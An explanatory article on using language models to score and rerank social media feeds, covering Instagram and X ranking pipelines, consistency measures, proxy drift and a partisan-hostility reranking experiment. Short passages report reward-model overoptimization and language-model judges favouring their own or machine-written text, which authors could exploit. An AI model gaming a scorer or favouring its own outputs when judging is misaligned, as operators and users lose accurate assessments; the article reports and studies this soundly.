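# Language models as scorers for reranking recommendations: reliability and proxy drift

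## How a language model scores and reorders recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects what to show a person from more material than anyone could look through, such as social media posts, videos or products in an online shop. Most large systems order items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. An operator can instead order items using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The operator gives the model a post and an aim stated in words, such as "less hostility between supporters of rival parties", and has it rate how well the post fits the aim. A model used this way is called a scorer. Reranking means reordering items that a recommender has already selected, here by the scorer's ratings. The scorer runs late in a long chain of computation, which limits what it can do.

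### From billions of posts to one screen

Explore, the page on which Instagram suggests photos and videos, is a well-documented example. In an engineering post, Meta (2023) describes four stages.

The first stage is retrieval, which cuts billions of items down to thousands. Several methods run side by side. Some pick out trending items, while others find items similar to those a user has liked or saved. One common method trains two neural networks, one that turns each user into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each item. Training pulls a user's list close to the lists of items the user engaged with, so at request time the system only has to look up the nearest items. The item lists can be stored in advance, which makes the method fast. However, neither network has access to facts about a particular user and item together, which are usually the most informative.

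Retrieval produces the candidate set. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) notes that this stage favours recall over precision, letting in some irrelevant items to avoid missing relevant ones and leaving slower models to filter out the irrelevant ones later. For Instagram Explore, the set holds up to 1,500 items, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Explore AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026.

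Next, a light model keeps the best 100 candidates, and a heavier one predicts the probability of many separate actions for each one that remains. The 2026 description lists dozens of these actions, including following the author, looking at a post for more than five seconds, watching over 95% of a video and clicking "Not Interested".

The system then combines these probabilities into one number per item, a weighted sum:

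value = W_click × P(click) + W_like × P(like) − W_see-less × P(see less) + …

The engineers choose the weights. A larger W_like moves up posts that the user will probably like, and the minus sign means that a predicted complaint lowers a post's value. Sorting the posts by this value gives the ranked list.

In the last stage, rules adjust that list. Meta gives two examples, removing potentially harmful posts and keeping posts by one author from following each other. (The 2026 page names only three stages and no separate reranking, so the boundaries between stages depend partly on how the system is described.) A language model is slower and more expensive to run than the other components, so it fits most naturally in this last stage, when a hundred items remain instead of billions. There it can only reorder the posts that retrieval passed on, so it can't promote a calm political post if the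 candidate set contains none.

### Aims that no log records

Platforms want revenue, users who come back, and sometimes civic benefits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post at one moment with any of these goals. Platforms can measure engagement on every post, so they use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The proxy is imperfect. Before 2012, when YouTube ranked by click-through rate, clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

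Some aims, such as reducing hostility, fit badly into this scheme. The log records a reply the same way whether the reader wrote it in agreement or in fury. Hostile posts may even get more engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, cites a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

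Breadth of viewpoint is a different problem because it is a property of the whole list rather than of any single item. Ten excellent posts can all make the same point. Asking users what they want does not solve this either. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might also reinforce echo chambers.

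The long-term benefit of a ranking change can take months or years to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment, using fewer quality terms in the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and a test of that length would have pointed to the wrong decision in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is far too little to trace to particular posts.

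As a partial remedy, platforms ask a small sample of users about single posts ("Is this post worth your time?") and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported that such predictions typically correlate with the real answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Better results are possible in some cases, but predicted answers can be a weak substitute for clicks.

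To build an ordinary classifier, someone must collect thousands of labelled examples of what it should detect, and must start again when the definition changes. A language model seems to avoid this work, because the definition goes into the prompt. The workshop's participants thought in 2024 that such models could make quality measures cheaper and faster, though Cunningham and colleagues call that part of the discussion much more speculative than the rest.

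The word "seems" matters here because a text contains only part of what these aims concern. Hostile wording appears in the text, but a reader's well-being next month doesn't. Even harassment is only partly visible there. Cunningham and colleagues point out that harassment classifiers can miss the experience of being harassed, which depends on things like the relationship between the two people and what else is happening in the target's life.

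### The case for modelling a value directly

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for using language models in this way. It starts from the claim that no feed is neutral. A formula built on likes, replies and return visits already encodes the individual values of personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Platforms have added corrections over the years, such as demoting clickbait or removing misinformation. Bernstein and colleagues consider these mostly ad hoc and think they address the real concern only indirectly, since cutting misinformation is a small part of what a thriving democracy needs.

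Their alternative borrows from social science. Social scientists have spent decades turning vague ideas into constructs, which are concepts with a fixed definition and a tested way of measuring them. Constructs often come with written instructions precise enough for two strangers to code the same text alike, and Bernstein and colleagues argue that these instructions are now precise enough for a language model too. The method is to pick a construct that measures the value, rewrite its codebook or survey as a prompt, check the model's ratings against those of trained people, and then add the ratings to the ranking formula. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, contrasts optimising for the value directly in this way with indirect methods such as balancing liberal and conservative items in a feed.

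The paper includes a sample prompt for rating a message's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3, based on three factors: actual support for violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A message with none of them gets 1, one with name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence gets 2, and one with all three gets 3. Unlike a learned click predictor, these rules are short and anyone can inspect them. But they don't cover every case. A message that calmly and politely calls for intimidating the other party meets only the first factor, and no rule assigns it a score. The model will return one anyway. The check against human ratings should catch this if the test set contains such messages.

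The paper itself raises the larger objections that somebody has to decide which values count and that values conflict. When Facebook gave more weight to interaction between friends, misinformation spread further. When it tried demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world", people used Facebook less and the company dropped the change. Stanford HAI's version responds that present systems have enough slack that modelling values explicitly could improve several outcomes at once, but it states this as a belief and offers no measurements. The YouTube experiment gives it some support, because the loss of watch time there was temporary, but that was one change on one platform. Facebook's reversal also suggests that a company may drop a change before learning whether the loss is temporary.

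### Two designs

The proposal of Bernstein and colleagues is the first of two designs that recur in research and in products. The scorer rates each item on a named construct, and the system adds the rating to the sum it already computes:

score(u, i) = Σ W_k × P_k(u, i) + v × r(i)

Here P_k(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on item i, r(i) is the language model's rating of the item, and v is the weight on that rating, which is negative if the construct is something to reduce. Suppose two posts have engagement sums of 0.60 and 0.45, and hostility ratings of 3 and 1. With v = −0.05, their scores are 0.45 and 0.40, so the more hostile post stays on top. With v = −0.10, their scores are 0.30 and 0.35, so the order flips. The scores are equal at v = −0.075. The operator chooses v based on how much engagement they will give up to reduce hostility, which facts about hostility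 alone can't settle, but an explicit weight at least makes this tradeoff visible.

The rating r(i) in the formula does not depend on the viewer, so the system can compute it once when a post appears and reuse it for everyone, as with the stored item lists in retrieval. Because the scale runs only from 1 to 3, many posts tie, and predicted engagement still decides the order among tied posts.

In the second design, the model receives the user's history, the candidates and an instruction, and returns a ranking. No explicit weight sets the trade-off between the instruction and the user's tastes. It depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's tendencies, so it is much harder to inspect. This design can personalise the ranking and follow an aim that concerns the whole list, but it needs a fresh run for every user. *Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier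 work as showing that language models that rank from a prompt alone are often brittle and tend to do worse than strong conventional rankers, especially with long histories and large candidate sets.

### One item, two items, or the whole list

Both designs can vary in how many items go into one prompt. In pointwise scoring, the model rates one item at a time; in pairwise scoring, it picks the better of two; and in listwise scoring, it orders the whole set.

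| | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls for n items | n | n(n − 1)/2 for every pair | 1 |
| Calls for 100 items | 100 | 4,950 | 1 |
| Does the answer depend on other candidates? | No | On one other | On all of them, and on their order in the prompt |
| Typical failure | Many ties; a scale that the model uses unevenly | Cycles: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Order effects; missing or repeated items |

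A sorting procedure can reduce the number of pairwise comparisons for 100 items to several hundred by inferring the other results from earlier ones. This works only if the answers contain no cycles. Asking about each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the item that comes first, doubles the number of queries.

Listwise scoring needs the fewest model calls, but the order of candidates in the prompt influences the resulting ranking, which is the weakness researchers worry about most. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by scoring each candidate separately. Their model writes out its reasoning from the user's history, a small added component turns that reasoning into a number, and the system sorts the candidates by number. A candidate's score cannot depend on its neighbours because they are not in the prompt. For the same reason, the method cannot detect that the third post repeats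 the first, so an aim like breadth of viewpoint needs either a listwise prompt or a separate rule that compares items after scoring. Zheng and colleagues use users' feedback on the ranked items as the training target, so their design removes a source of inconsistency without changing what the ranking is meant to achieve.

### Consistency and validity

A scorer is consistent if it gives the same answer when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the candidates. A consistent scorer can still be invalid, meaning that its scores don't measure what they are meant to measure.

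Automatic essay graders, though not language models, show that a scorer can be consistent without measuring quality. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes grading programs, used in at least 22 US states, that focus mainly on sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement. They give high scores to computer-generated gibberish that contains plenty of sophisticated words. Measuring such features again gives the same result, so the same gibberish should get the same high score every time. A consistency test would therefore miss the flaw, which can be found only by comparing the scores with human readers' judgments.

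Inconsistency limits how valid a scorer can be, because if two runs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Consistency is also easier to check than validity, because checking it requires no human ratings.

The usual way to check this is with Kendall's tau, which measures how far two orders agree. In this invented example, a scorer rates five posts, A to E, from 0 to 100 for how constructive they are, then rates them again after someone shuffles the prompt.

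| Post | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 71 |
| B | 74 | 77 |
| C | 61 | 40 |
| D | 45 | 58 |
| E | 30 | 49 |

Run 1 orders five posts A, B, C, D, E, and run 2 orders them B, A, D, E, C. Five posts make ten pairs. The runs disagree about which post ranks higher in three pairs (A and B, C and D, C and E) and agree on the other seven. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for a complete reversal, and around 0 for unrelated orders.

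Tau weights every pair equally, which does not match how people use a feed. It would be 0.8 whether the runs differed only in the order of A and B or only in the order of D and E, but the first difference changes the post at the top of the screen, while the second affects a post that many users never scroll to. The simple formula also assumes no ties, so coarse ratings require a corrected version. Finally, tau between two runs does not measure validity. If the second run had repeated the first exactly, tau would be 1, even if careful human readers would have put the five posts in the opposite order.

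Four other measures come up when researchers compare a scorer with people:

- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.
- Precision is the share of the items flagged by the scorer that really belong to the class in question.
- Recall is the share of the items in the class that the scorer flags.
- AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random item from the class above a random item from outside it, where 0.5 is chance.

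Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance, which is high when one answer is common. For example, two people who each mark a random tenth of all posts as hostile will agree on 82% of the posts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa is 0. For reranking, AUC and tau are usually more informative than precision and recall, which depend on a cut-off, because a scorer with a badly chosen threshold can still put the posts in a sensible order.

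### Four routes of proxy drift

All of these measures describe a scorer on a fixed set of items. Once its scores determine what people see, the relation between score and goal can change. Proxy drift is the widening gap between a proxy and its goal as a system, its operators or the people who write its content optimise the proxy. The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

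**Selection on noise.** In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. An item with a very high proxy score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favor, so the top-scoring item tends to be worse than its score suggests. For example, if a platform uses the survey predictions with a correlation of 0.2 to show each user the post with the highest predicted answer, it will select posts the user would value but also posts the predictor overrates. The loss in quality depends on the number of candidates and shrinks as the predictor becomes more accurate, but according to Manheim and Garrabrant, the effect occurs with any inexact measure.

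**Extreme cases.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range may fail at the far end, where the system has seen few examples or other factors are at work. *Embedded Agency (2019)* likens selection on noise to interpolation and this failure to extrapolation, and adds that this failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, fits the pattern. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, users rated a smaller share than average "good for the world" and a larger share "bad for the world". The analysis does not establish the cause, but it shows that a platform cannot assume that what holds for typical posts also holds for its most widely seen ones.

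A **broken causal link** occurs when the operator raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Google wrote in 2012 that more watching on YouTube was a sign of happier viewers, which was a fair reading as long as viewers chose each video themselves. If a video site with the same measure then started playing the next video automatically, watch time would go up even if viewers were no happier. A language model used as a scorer can have a related flaw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a learned scorer that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that label for cases in which the operator intervenes, so under their stricter definition, selecting from existing answers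 would count as one of the two preceding types. Under either label, it is useful to find out which feature of the text raises the score.

People with their own goals learn what the proxy rewards and supply it. Thomas and Uminsky mention fake clicks, fake reviews and fake followers, and the marketplaces that sell them. People also game safety controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that users file complaints against posts or block accounts to lower their ranking for everyone else, and that some platforms now cap the influence of such signals.

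Replacing clicks with a language model's ratings changes the balance among the four. If the model's judgements are good, there is less noise to select on. Strategic response could well get easier, though. An author needs other accounts to act in order to fake engagement, but has full control over the wording of a post, and anyone with access to a similar model can test versions until one scores well. Raising the weight v in the first design makes a good rating worth more to an author, which adds to the pressure on the proxy and so to Goodhart effects. Bernstein and colleagues leave open whether platforms should publish the values they encode. Publishing the rubric would let outsiders audit it, but would also show authors what to write.

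## X's feed: a Grok-based model that predicts engagement

X, formerly Twitter, shows users a feed called "For You" by default. In October 2025 Elon Musk, who controls X, announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, would take over ranking this feed. According to TBPN Digest's *X overhauls recommendation algorithm* (2025), Grok would read every post and video, the new system would replace the old one within four to six weeks, and users could ask Grok to change what they see. Such a system would be a scorer on a very large scale. However, the ranking model in the code X has published since January 2026 uses Grok's architecture to predict engagement, and a separate service reads the posts and videos.

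### Two pools of posts and one sum

The main public account of the ranking is xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for the code. Candidate posts come from two pools. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches the rest of X for posts that match the user's past engagement, using the same kind of paired neural networks as Instagram Explore. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

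Phoenix then ranks both pools together. It uses the user's recent history to estimate the probability that they will take each of 15 actions on each candidate post. In the January version, that history was the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today. Eleven of the actions are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on a post or following its author. The other four are clicking "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, as on Instagram, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

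Suppose the candidate posts for one user include one that mocks the party she votes for and one about pruning roses. All the numbers in this table, including the weights, are invented.

| Action | Weight | Mocking post: probability | Adds | Roses post: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.1200 | 0.120 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 0.0040 | 0.040 |
| Repost | 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0200 | 0.080 |
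| Mute author | −20 | 0.003 | −0.060 | 0.0005 | −0.010 |
| Block author | −30 | 0.002 | −0.060 | 0.0002 | −0.006 |
| Report | −60 | 0.001 | −0.060 | 0.0001 | −0.006 |
| **Score** | | | **0.240** | | **0.218** |

The mocking post wins, although she is less likely to like or repost it and ten times as likely to report it. Its lead comes entirely from replies, and the score doesn't account for why she would reply. If the engineers halved the weight on replies, the roses would win by 0.198 to 0.090.

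After computing the sum, the system lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and sorts the posts by score. A final filter removes spam, deleted posts and violent material.

The list of predictions has grown since January. *x-algo*, a file-by-file analysis of the May 2026 code, counts 19 predicted actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, counts about sixty predictions, some of continuous quantities such as the seconds a user will spend on a post. The system still multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

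PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) lists the real weights, the training data and the advertising system as missing from X's January release. X published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, as relayed by Social Media Today, reads the weights as giving about 20 points for copying a post's link to share it, 40 times as much as for a like, and about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message. A like is therefore worth about 0.5 points, so a 1% chance of a reply adds twice as much to a post's score as a 5% chance of a like.

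### Grok's architecture without Grok's reading

xAI calls Phoenix a "Grok-based transformer", which is accurate but easy to misunderstand. A transformer is a design for neural networks that process sequences and learn which elements of a sequence bear on which others. In a chatbot, the sequence consists of fragments of text, and the network learns to predict the next fragment. xAI took its implementation of this design from Grok-1, an earlier model that it had released openly, and adapted it. In Phoenix the sequence consists of a person's past actions on posts, followed by the candidates, and the network learns to predict what the person will do with each candidate.

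The wording of a post may not affect its score. xAI's documentation describes a lookup by hash functions, which turn an identifier into positions in a table of learned numbers. *x-algo* concludes that the ranker doesn't use the text of posts, only hashed identifiers of posts, authors and users and the record of who engaged with what. (This analysis is part of a toolkit for gaining followers, so its advice deserves less trust than its account of the code.) If this is right, replacing every word of a post wouldn't change the score Phoenix gives it, as long as its identifier and engagement record stayed the same.

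Unlike a language model scorer, Phoenix has no way to take an aim stated in words, such as "less hostile". Its operators can only add predicted actions or change the weights on them. A larger or more accurate network would predict replies better, including angry ones, but it would still have this limit.

Phoenix is very consistent, though. As in the design of Zheng and colleagues, one candidate's score cannot depend on the others, so shuffling the candidates doesn't change their scores. But this consistency doesn't change what the model predicts, which is engagement such as whether someone will reply.

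### What Grok itself reads

X reads and scores posts with a separate service called Grox. The release of 15 May 2026 added this service, which xAI describes as a pipeline for understanding content, with uses such as detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's policies. Aras examined the files in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* and found that Grox returns a quality score for a post, a "slop" score (slop is slang for low-quality mass-produced material, much of it machine-made), a description, tags and topics, among other fields. It also gives replies a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account.

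Aras found that the files refer to a folder of prompts that X left out of the release, so outsiders can't tell from it what Grox's "quality" score is meant to measure. Without the prompt, they also can't run the comparison with trained human raters that Bernstein and colleagues treat as essential. The May code is good evidence that X built a service to rate posts and replies, but it doesn't show how the live feed uses the scores, or whether a poor quality rating moves a post down at all. The part that assembles the feed doesn't compile, because 16 of its files depend on a shared module that is also missing.

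The first published code for Grox dates from May 2026, though X could have begun using it earlier. xAI's January 2026 documentation has no section on Grox, and researchers who examined the January code for Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* found Grok's role in ranking unclear. Social Media Today reported that Musk said in January the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November 2025, but that phrase could equally describe an engagement predictor or a model that reads posts.

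X's code releases have also fallen short of Musk's promises. In January he promised new code every four weeks, with notes on the changes, but the next update listed in xAI's documentation came almost four months later. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and objected that such releases create a pretence of transparency. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the public code. The August release partly met that promise by covering the For You feed and its filters. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* adds that some unnamed academics could look at the code beforehand, which is useful but does not test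 what runs on X's servers.

On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes, and that X was moving away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. If that happens, the model's target would depart from everything in the sum above. The October 2025 plan is a reason for caution, because Musk gave that system a timeline of four to six weeks, and seven months later the published ranker still predicted engagement.

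### Where engagement and users' wishes part

None of this would matter much if people engaged mainly with what they want to see. Two studies of the platform suggest otherwise.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's stated values with what X shows them. Participants reported their basic values, such as openness to change, and their political leanings. The researchers then recorded how participants engaged with posts on X and how those posts reflected their values. Posts from accounts that participants followed reflected their stated values, but the values in content the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those stated values, according to a passage quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

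Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that they made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to carry disproportionate weight. Epstein describes a loop in which someone replies angrily to a post, the system learns that this person responds to such posts, and it shows them more. In the weights published in August, a reply is worth about ten likes, which fits this account, but platforms change their weights often, so they may have been different during the study.

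Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. In a post of 18 August 2026, quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait and said that X had since multiplied its weight by 15 for posts by friends. He claimed that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but he offered no measurements that others could check, and Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed. An engagement sum can be adjusted only through the recorded facts it uses and the weights it gives them. X used friendship, which tends to go with friendlier replies, to adjust the reply weight. This makes the score a better proxy, but the system has no model for detecting angry replies, so it will still reward a quarrel between friends.

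The other study, the audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* mentioned earlier, asked people about individual posts. Smitha Milli and colleagues ran it in February 2023, when Twitter still used its older ranking system. About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected the posts at the top of their personalised feed and the posts that a chronological feed would have shown them at the same moment. For posts from both sets, the users then reported what emotion the author expressed, how the post made them feel about their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

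Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Readers said such posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same posts by the users' own answers about what they wanted to see, which gave a calmer but possibly more one-sided feed. Such a feed could become an echo chamber because people can also rate a post down for coming from the other side. Because the reordering relied on answers people had already given about posts the existing system had already found, it could not show how people would behave after a month with such a feed or how authors would respond to it.

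### Why better prediction does not close the gap

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer an explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They consider a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, and show that it can still fail. Their argument doesn't depend on the platform having an incentive to make people angry so that they see more advertisements.

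In their model, a user has inconsistent preferences. An impulsive part of the mind decides, item by item, whether to keep scrolling, while another part considers the longer run and judges whether the time was well spent. The same log of a forty-minute session could come from posts that were worth the time or from posts that were each just tempting enough to lead to the next. Whether a change that raises engagement also makes users happier depends on which features of the content it increases. Adding more of what people value on reflection raises both engagement and happiness, but adding more of what they find hard to resist can raise engagement while lowering happiness.

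This is a problem for a system like Phoenix, because a better predictor predicts behaviour more accurately, and for some content only the user's impulsive part drives that behaviour. This model of users could also explain the Facebook experiment described earlier, in which a feed with fewer quality terms raised activity at first and lowered it in the long run. Users may have kept scrolling on impulse at first and later decided to cut back. The experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause, and other explanations, such as a gradual loss of good authors, would also fit.

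Milli and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because stated preferences can also be unreliable. People may say they want serious news and then be bored by it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue only that a platform cannot tell from behaviour alone which of two quite different users it is dealing with, not that it should believe whatever people say.

### How much harm follows

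A feed can show readers more anger than they want without changing their attitudes much. The best-known evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, and more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not change significantly.

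That result is evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement is a main cause of polarisation, at least over three months. The obvious alternative, a chronological feed, contained more untrustworthy material.

A newer experiment on X suggests otherwise. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release on a study of nearly 5,000 X users, reports that turning on the For You feed may shift political opinions towards more conservative views, and that the effect persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. This persistence could explain part of the disagreement. If the algorithm's influence lasts, switching it off for people who have used it for years will have little effect, even if it changed their views earlier. The platforms and years also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

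Both experiments compare a whole ranking system with none, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing one factor, such as partisan hostility, while keeping the system in place. The field experiment on X feeds in the next section tested that kind of change.

### Authors who know what the feed rewards

Authors notice which posts do well and can adjust what they post, which the discussion so far has not considered. When Twitter released an earlier version of its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed some of what it revealed but warned that people could use the information to game the system. The weights have been public again since August 2026.

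People who post can adapt to the ranking without seeing its code. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million posts. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. People learned in the same way in accompanying experiments where the researchers controlled the feedback. Probably few of the Twitter users were trying to manipulate anything. An engagement ranking adds to this effect by showing successful posts to more people, so the proxy gradually changes the posts it selects from.

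A model that reads posts, like Grox, gives authors a different target, the wording it rates highly, and they can use another language model to produce that wording. This raises the question of whether language models rate text more highly when a language model wrote it.

Several experiments suggest that language models favour text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open ones, consistently tended to choose the item described by a model. To check whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose, and people favoured those descriptions less strongly than the models did.

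*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports a narrower bias, in which models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries above those by other models or people, even where human readers judged the quality equal. The models could also recognise their own writing better than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise it better or worse, the bias grew or shrank accordingly. This makes it more likely that part of the score came from familiarity with the text rather than its quality.

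These experiments used older models and mostly tested product blurbs, abstracts and summaries rather than short posts. Nobody has publicly shown that Grok has the same bias when it rates posts on X. If it does, an author could raise a post's quality score by having a model reword it without changing its meaning, and authors who write for themselves would be at a growing disadvantage. The slop score might counteract this if it catches fluent machine-written text as well as clumsy text.

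## Scoring partisan hostility in posts: from codebook to field experiment

A group of American researchers built a scorer to detect partisan hostility, and far more is public about it than about X's Grox. They have published its definitions and prompts, a comparison with human raters, and experiments on how readers feel after its scores are used to reorder their feed. The project puts into practice the proposal of Bernstein and colleagues, several of whom worked on it. The researchers aim to reduce affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy.

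### From survey questions to a prompt

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from eight variables that Voelkel and colleagues had combined into one measure of antidemocratic attitudes:

- partisan animosity: dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices: willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain
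- support for partisan violence: willingness to use violent tactics against the other side
- support for undemocratic candidates: willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own side elected
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- social distrust: distrust of people in general
- social distance: resistance to personal contact with opposing partisans
- biased evaluation of politicised facts: scepticism about facts that favour the other party's worldview

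Political scientists measure these attitudes by asking people questions, but a ranking system has to find them in posts. Jia and colleagues turned the variables into a codebook for judging how far a post promotes each attitude, and human annotators used it to score a prepared set of political posts. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.895. Agreement this high means the codebook left the annotators little room for individual interpretation.

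The researchers then rewrote the codebook as prompts for GPT-4, without worked examples, and added up the model's eight scores for each post. These totals had a Spearman's rho of 0.75 with the human totals. Like Kendall's tau, rho measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rho of 0.75 means the model and the annotators put about 78% of pairs of posts in the same order.

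### Readers of a prepared feed

Before using the model, Jia and colleagues tested whether reranking by the human scores affected readers. They showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans different versions of a political feed, or no feed at all. Some versions followed familiar rules, such as ordering by engagement or time, or alternating liberal and conservative sources. Three others used the human scores to move antidemocratic posts to the bottom, replace them with pro-democratic posts, or put warnings on them.

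Moving the posts to the bottom reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the engagement ranking, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. An effect of 0.25 means the average reader of the reordered feed was less hostile than about 60% of those who saw the engagement ranking. Neither change lowered engagement or people's ratings of the feed, and participants did not see either as a threat to free speech.

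Careful human scores had made a difference, so the researchers could test the model as a substitute. If those scores had made no difference, the construct would have been at fault, and a better prompt could not have helped. In another experiment, with 558 people, the researchers moved posts down by GPT-4's scores, and the reduction was again 0.25 standard deviations. The model's disagreements with the annotators apparently did little to weaken the effect, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest loss. The experiment also used posts the researchers had chosen, so it could not show what would happen in people's own feeds.

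### Intercepting the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran that test on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Such experiments usually need the platform's collaboration, which, as *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* points out, researchers rarely get. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension instead. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the extension in detail and is the source of the detailed figures below.

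When a participant opens the "For You" feed, X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server, where RoBERTa, a small and fast language model, picks out the political posts. The researchers had trained RoBERTa on 45,000 posts labelled by GPT-4. Against human labels on 300 posts, its precision was 92% and its recall about 90%.

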